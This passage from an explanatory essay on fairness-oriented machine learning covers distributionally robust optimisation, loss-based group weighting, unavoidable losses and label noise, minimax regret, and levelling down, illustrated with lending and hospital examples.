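where ℓ is a person's loss. Anyone with a loss below ρ has no weight, and everyone else's weight is proportional to the amount by which their loss exceeds it. If ρ is 0.3 and three people have losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the person with the largest loss counts three times as much as the one in the middle, and the third doesn't count at all.

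The planner can set the method to protect every group above a certain size, such as 10 per cent of the population, without knowing who belongs to which group. The full objective then gives an upper limit on the average loss of any such group. This limit is close to the true figure if people in the same group have similar losses. If a few people in a well-served group have very large losses, the method may concentrate on them and do little for the group that is worst served on average.

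Hashimoto and colleagues studied services that lose the users they serve badly. A group that gets poor predictions shrinks, provides less training data and gets even worse predictions. In one simulation, two groups started equal in size and equally well served. Under plain training, small random differences grew until one group had almost disappeared after 500 rounds. Their method kept accuracy at about 80 per cent.

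They also tested an autocomplete system on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. Paid online workers retyped the tweets, rated the system and said whether they would use it again. The researchers used these answers to simulate how the user base would change. For the African-American English tweets, the method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share of users who would stay from 70 to 85 per cent. Satisfaction fell slightly for the Standard American English tweets.

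Hashimoto and colleagues consider their method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice or admissions. The people with the largest losses may not belong to the groups that have suffered discrimination, so a planner who uses the method to help those groups could end up protecting other people.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) reviews evidence that balanced sampling and fixed weights remain competitive with more elaborate methods. It also cites a finding that fine-tuning a pretrained model on a small balanced dataset can give much more robust results than fine-tuning it on a large unbalanced one. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated part of Byrd and Lipton's work on a small scale and again found that importance weights mattered early in training but not later.

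Adaptive weights can still make a large difference where plain training fails badly. In an experiment in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025), plain training classified only 8 per cent of the worst-served group correctly, compared with 3 per cent for a robust method that does not use groups and 56 per cent for group DRO. A new variant that allows for uncertainty about each group's data reached 61 per cent, but results varied enough between runs that its advantage over group DRO may be due to chance.

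Groups also change after training. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) altered the mix of species within the minority group in Waterbirds. Most existing methods then did considerably worse for the worst-served group, and one that had been among the best lost about 35 per cent. The paper's new method, which prepares for changes within groups as well as between them, held up well. A good score for the worst-served group in current data is therefore weak evidence that the model will serve that group well later.

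### Losses that no model can remove

Under any method that derives weights from losses, a group can receive a large weight either because the model fits it poorly or because its outcomes are unpredictable. With the exponential objective at λ = 5, an unavoidable extra loss of 0.3 multiplies a group's weight by exp(1.5), or about 4.5. Training then reduces accuracy for other groups, even though it may be unable to improve accuracy for this one.

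In the patient records, about 4.1 per cent of patients aged 75 to 89 died in hospital, compared with 0.6 per cent of those aged 30 to 44. A model that gave every patient the death rate of their age group would have an average logarithmic loss of 0.170 for the older patients and 0.037 for the younger ones. At λ = 5, each older patient would have nearly twice the weight of a younger one, only because deaths are more common in that group. Pfohl and colleagues tried subtracting this baseline loss from each group's loss. Of their versions of group DRO, this one did the least damage when they grouped patients by age.

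Errors in the records cause even more trouble. Suppose a good model gives a set of borrowers a 95 per cent chance of repaying, and all of them repay, but the bank has wrongly recorded one in a hundred as a defaulter. The squared error is 0.0025 for a correct record and 0.9025 for a wrong one. With λ = 5, each wrong record has 90 times the weight of a correct one, so the wrong records have 48 per cent of the total weight, compared with 1 per cent under fixed weights. Training then lowers the predictions for everyone who resembles these borrowers. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that someone could exploit this deliberately, since false records with high losses can easily look like a minority group.

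Rigobon, by contrast, argues that a Rawlsian designer judges the model by the person with the largest loss, so discarding that person as noise would defeat the purpose. He also notes that if one person alone has the largest loss under the best model, the model has reached the limit of what it can predict for that person. Both concerns are reasonable, and the size of a loss doesn't show whether the bank has neglected a borrower or mistyped her record. Somebody has to check the records with the largest losses by hand, which is manageable if there are few of them.

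### Measuring regret

To avoid trying to reduce unavoidable losses, a planner can compare each group's loss with the lowest loss any available model could achieve for that group. The difference is the group's *regret*, or *excess risk*. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose minimising the largest regret instead of the largest loss.

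They construct a case with one predictable group and one noisy group, in which the minimax model has a worst regret of 0.21 and the regret-based model has 0.03. Losses such as these would produce those figures:

| Model | Loss, predictable group | Loss, noisy group | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.21 |

A minimax planner chooses B, which raises the predictable group's loss by 0.21 to lower the noisy group's by 0.03. A planner who minimises regret chooses A. She could also apply λ to regrets. In the bank's problem, an unavoidable loss of 0.5 for each minority customer raised the risk-averse planner's θ from 0.4 to 0.58, and subtracting that loss would return θ to 0.4.

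To use regret, she must estimate the best achievable loss for each group, which is hardest for small groups. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) develops faster ways to train with this objective. In related work, *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) gives a guarantee that holds even when labels are arbitrary. The guarantee is relative to the best-fitting model and covers only a single artificial neuron.

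The best achievable loss also depends on choices the bank has made. If the bank records mortgage payments but not rent, every model it can train may predict poorly for tenants. Their loss would then count as unavoidable and their regret could be close to zero, although the bank could serve them better by collecting rent records. Regret is also better suited to losses that measure prediction error than to losses that measure how people fare, because the planner may want to count all of the loss when it is real hardship, as in the bank's problem.

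### Levelling down

Unavoidable losses also create a problem for planners who want equal results. *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) proves that if two groups must have the same average loss, that loss can't be lower than the best achievable for the harder group. Suppose a model could give 80 per cent of the population a loss of 0.05, but no model can get below 0.35 for the other 20 per cent. Equalising the two groups' losses would then raise the population average from 0.11 to at least 0.35, without any improvement for the worse-served group.

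Philosophers call this *levelling down*. The objection is that a change that harms some people and helps nobody can hardly be an improvement. It is also a practical concern. Pfohl and colleagues cite earlier work in which training with parity constraints often failed to improve the model for any group, and could make it worse for all of them, including those it already served badly.

A planner who uses positive group weights or a finite λ never favours such a change, but a pure minimax planner is indifferent to it when the largest loss stays the same. She can avoid the waste by choosing the model with the lowest average loss among those that minimise the largest loss.

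A regulator might still threaten lenders with a parity requirement, because a bank that would have to serve everyone badly has a strong reason to learn to serve the harder group well. Whether that works depends on why the group's loss is so high. Than shows that such gaps can come from unpredictable outcomes, but also from too little data or too simple a model, both of which banks can address. Pfohl and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for hospitals, where improving predictions for a badly served group may require more records or better measurements rather than different weights.
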